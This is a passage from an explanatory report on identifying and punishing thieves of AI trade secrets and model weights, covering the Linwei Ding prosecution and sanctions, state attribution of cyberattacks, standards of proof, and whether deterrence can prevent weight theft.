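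The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that identifying a client can be very different from identifying a thief. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files concerned the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's identification card while Ding was in China, to make it look as though he was at work. A badge record shows only that the badge was used, so investigators need other evidence, such as camera footage, to show who was carrying it.

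In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the trade-secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

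The espionage charges required proof that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria ruled that the evidence could not prove this. Ding had discussed a job with one Chinese company and founded another, but working for a Chinese company is not the same as working for the Chinese state. He did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023.

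Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October, the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

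### From an attack to a state

When the thief is an outside hacker, investigators may have no employee to question. They usually start with technical traces: code and servers also used in earlier attacks, language settings, and the hours when the attackers seem to work. The last address in a gate's log often belongs to a rented or hacked computer in an uninvolved country.

Attackers can fake many of these traces. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained data that pointed to North Korean hackers. The security company Kaspersky found that this data didn't fit the rest of the program, so someone had probably copied it in to mislead investigators. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

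The value of a trace depends on how rarely other groups leave it. Suppose investigators think there is a 25 percent chance that a particular state is responsible, then find code that appears in 80 percent of that state's operations and 10 percent of everyone else's. The chance rises to about 73 percent. If other groups have copied the code, so that it appears in 40 percent of their operations, the same discovery raises the chance only to 40 percent.

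Governments can add evidence that companies don't have, such as intercepted messages and human sources. This evidence is more likely to show who ordered an operation. US intelligence agencies usually label their judgements as high, moderate or low confidence, based on the quality of the evidence. Confidence is separate from probability, so an agency can consider a state's involvement very likely but have only moderate confidence in that estimate because it depends on a few sources.

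Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can usually trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group. They think publicly proving who was responsible is harder, so the accused state can deny involvement. For example, publishing an intercepted message might convince other countries, but it would also reveal to the attackers which of their channels had been intercepted.

Companies sometimes make such attributions themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic described a hacking campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, and said the methods were consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group based in Russia. It also blamed operators linked to Alibaba for the largest of the distillation campaigns described earlier, which used more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting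 its Claude models*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check either claim.

### How much proof is enough?

The proof required depends on what someone wants to do with the finding. The table gives the usual standards in the United States.

| Who decides | Usual standard | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Its own judgement | Closed accounts, dismissal, a report to the police |
| Civil court | More likely than not | Damages, an order to stop using the model |
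| Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines, restitution |
| Government imposing sanctions | Officials' own findings, sometimes from secret evidence | Blocked property, limits on trade and loans |

A company can act quickly on limited evidence, but it can also misjudge an attack. According to IAPS, after a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government, and chose not to notify the authorities. OpenAI may have been right, but intelligence agencies, which might have known more about the attacker, could not check that judgement if they didn't know about the breach. IAPS recommends a system for AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses.

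A criminal jury must consider each charge separately, so it may accept only part of the prosecution's case. Prosecutors accused Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, of stealing turbine designs, and the jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven, according to UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023).

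Sanctions don't require a trial. On 19 October 2026, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions don't contradict Chhabria's ruling, because the department did not have to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

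### What can a government do to the thief?

Prosecution works best against people the authorities can arrest, such as employees and, occasionally, foreign spies. Yanjun Xu, the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, received 20 years in prison in 2022. Hackers who stay in a country that won't extradite them face little more than travel restrictions.

Sanctions can reach companies abroad that benefit from a theft. The listing of a MiraclePlus investment fund in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) blocks all the fund's property under US jurisdiction, bans transactions with it except imports of goods, and restricts loans from US banks. These measures could do serious damage to a company that needs American customers or investors, but less to one that sells mainly at home or to its own government.

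The US government first used the law behind these sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). That case involved Peter Williams, who stole eight secret software exploits from the US defence contractor he worked for. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes sanctions against a Russian broker of such exploits. The case suggests that the government could legally sanction buyers of stolen weights, even if someone else carried out the theft.

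A government could also restrict exports of AI chips to the thief. This would limit how many people could use a stolen model at once, and how easily the thief could train improved versions. But it would do little to stop a small group from using the model, because a single server with eight large accelerators can hold a terabyte of weights, and a state could find one server for work it considered important.

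None of these measures recovers the stolen copy. Investigators might recover it if they caught an insider before that person passed it on, so identifying the thief within days could be much more useful than doing so after a year. Even then, they would have trouble proving that no other copy existed. A late identification can still help the developer close the path the thief used and protect the next model.

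### Can the threat of punishment prevent a theft?

If deterrence persuades a thief not to take the weights, there is no stolen copy to recover. In the survey for Gekker and colleagues' paper, experts rated a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority. That ranking comes from the scores of 14 workshop participants. The strategy is ranked first in the paper's tables but tenth in the heading of the chapter about it. It is not among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

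The proposal has two parts. A detailed and largely secret policy would guide US agencies on how to respond to theft or sabotage. A shorter public statement would warn other states of consequences such as sanctions, without committing the government to an exact response. Gekker and colleagues argue that adversaries may currently expect no serious consequences, because private companies own the models and the government has not said how it would react to an attack on them. They also note that no US office is responsible for developing such a strategy.

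The size of the threat matters as well as its clarity. In a simple model, punishment deters a theft only if:

chance of a response × cost of the response > value of the stolen model

If a state valued a model at $2 billion and saw a 40 percent chance of a response, the response would have to cost it more than $5 billion to deter the theft. Sanctions on a start-up and its investors are unlikely to cost the state nearly that much. A larger response might also harm the country that imposes it, or lead to retaliation.

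Better evidence would make a response more likely, which is one reason to keep reliable logs even though they can't stop a theft in progress. But a state that expects to deny responsibility successfully may still take the risk. Gekker and colleagues say that publicly naming AI models as strategic assets, which is meant to deter attacks, could encourage them by drawing attention to the models' value and vulnerability. They don't expect perfect deterrence and would count even a modest fall in the number or severity of attacks as a success.
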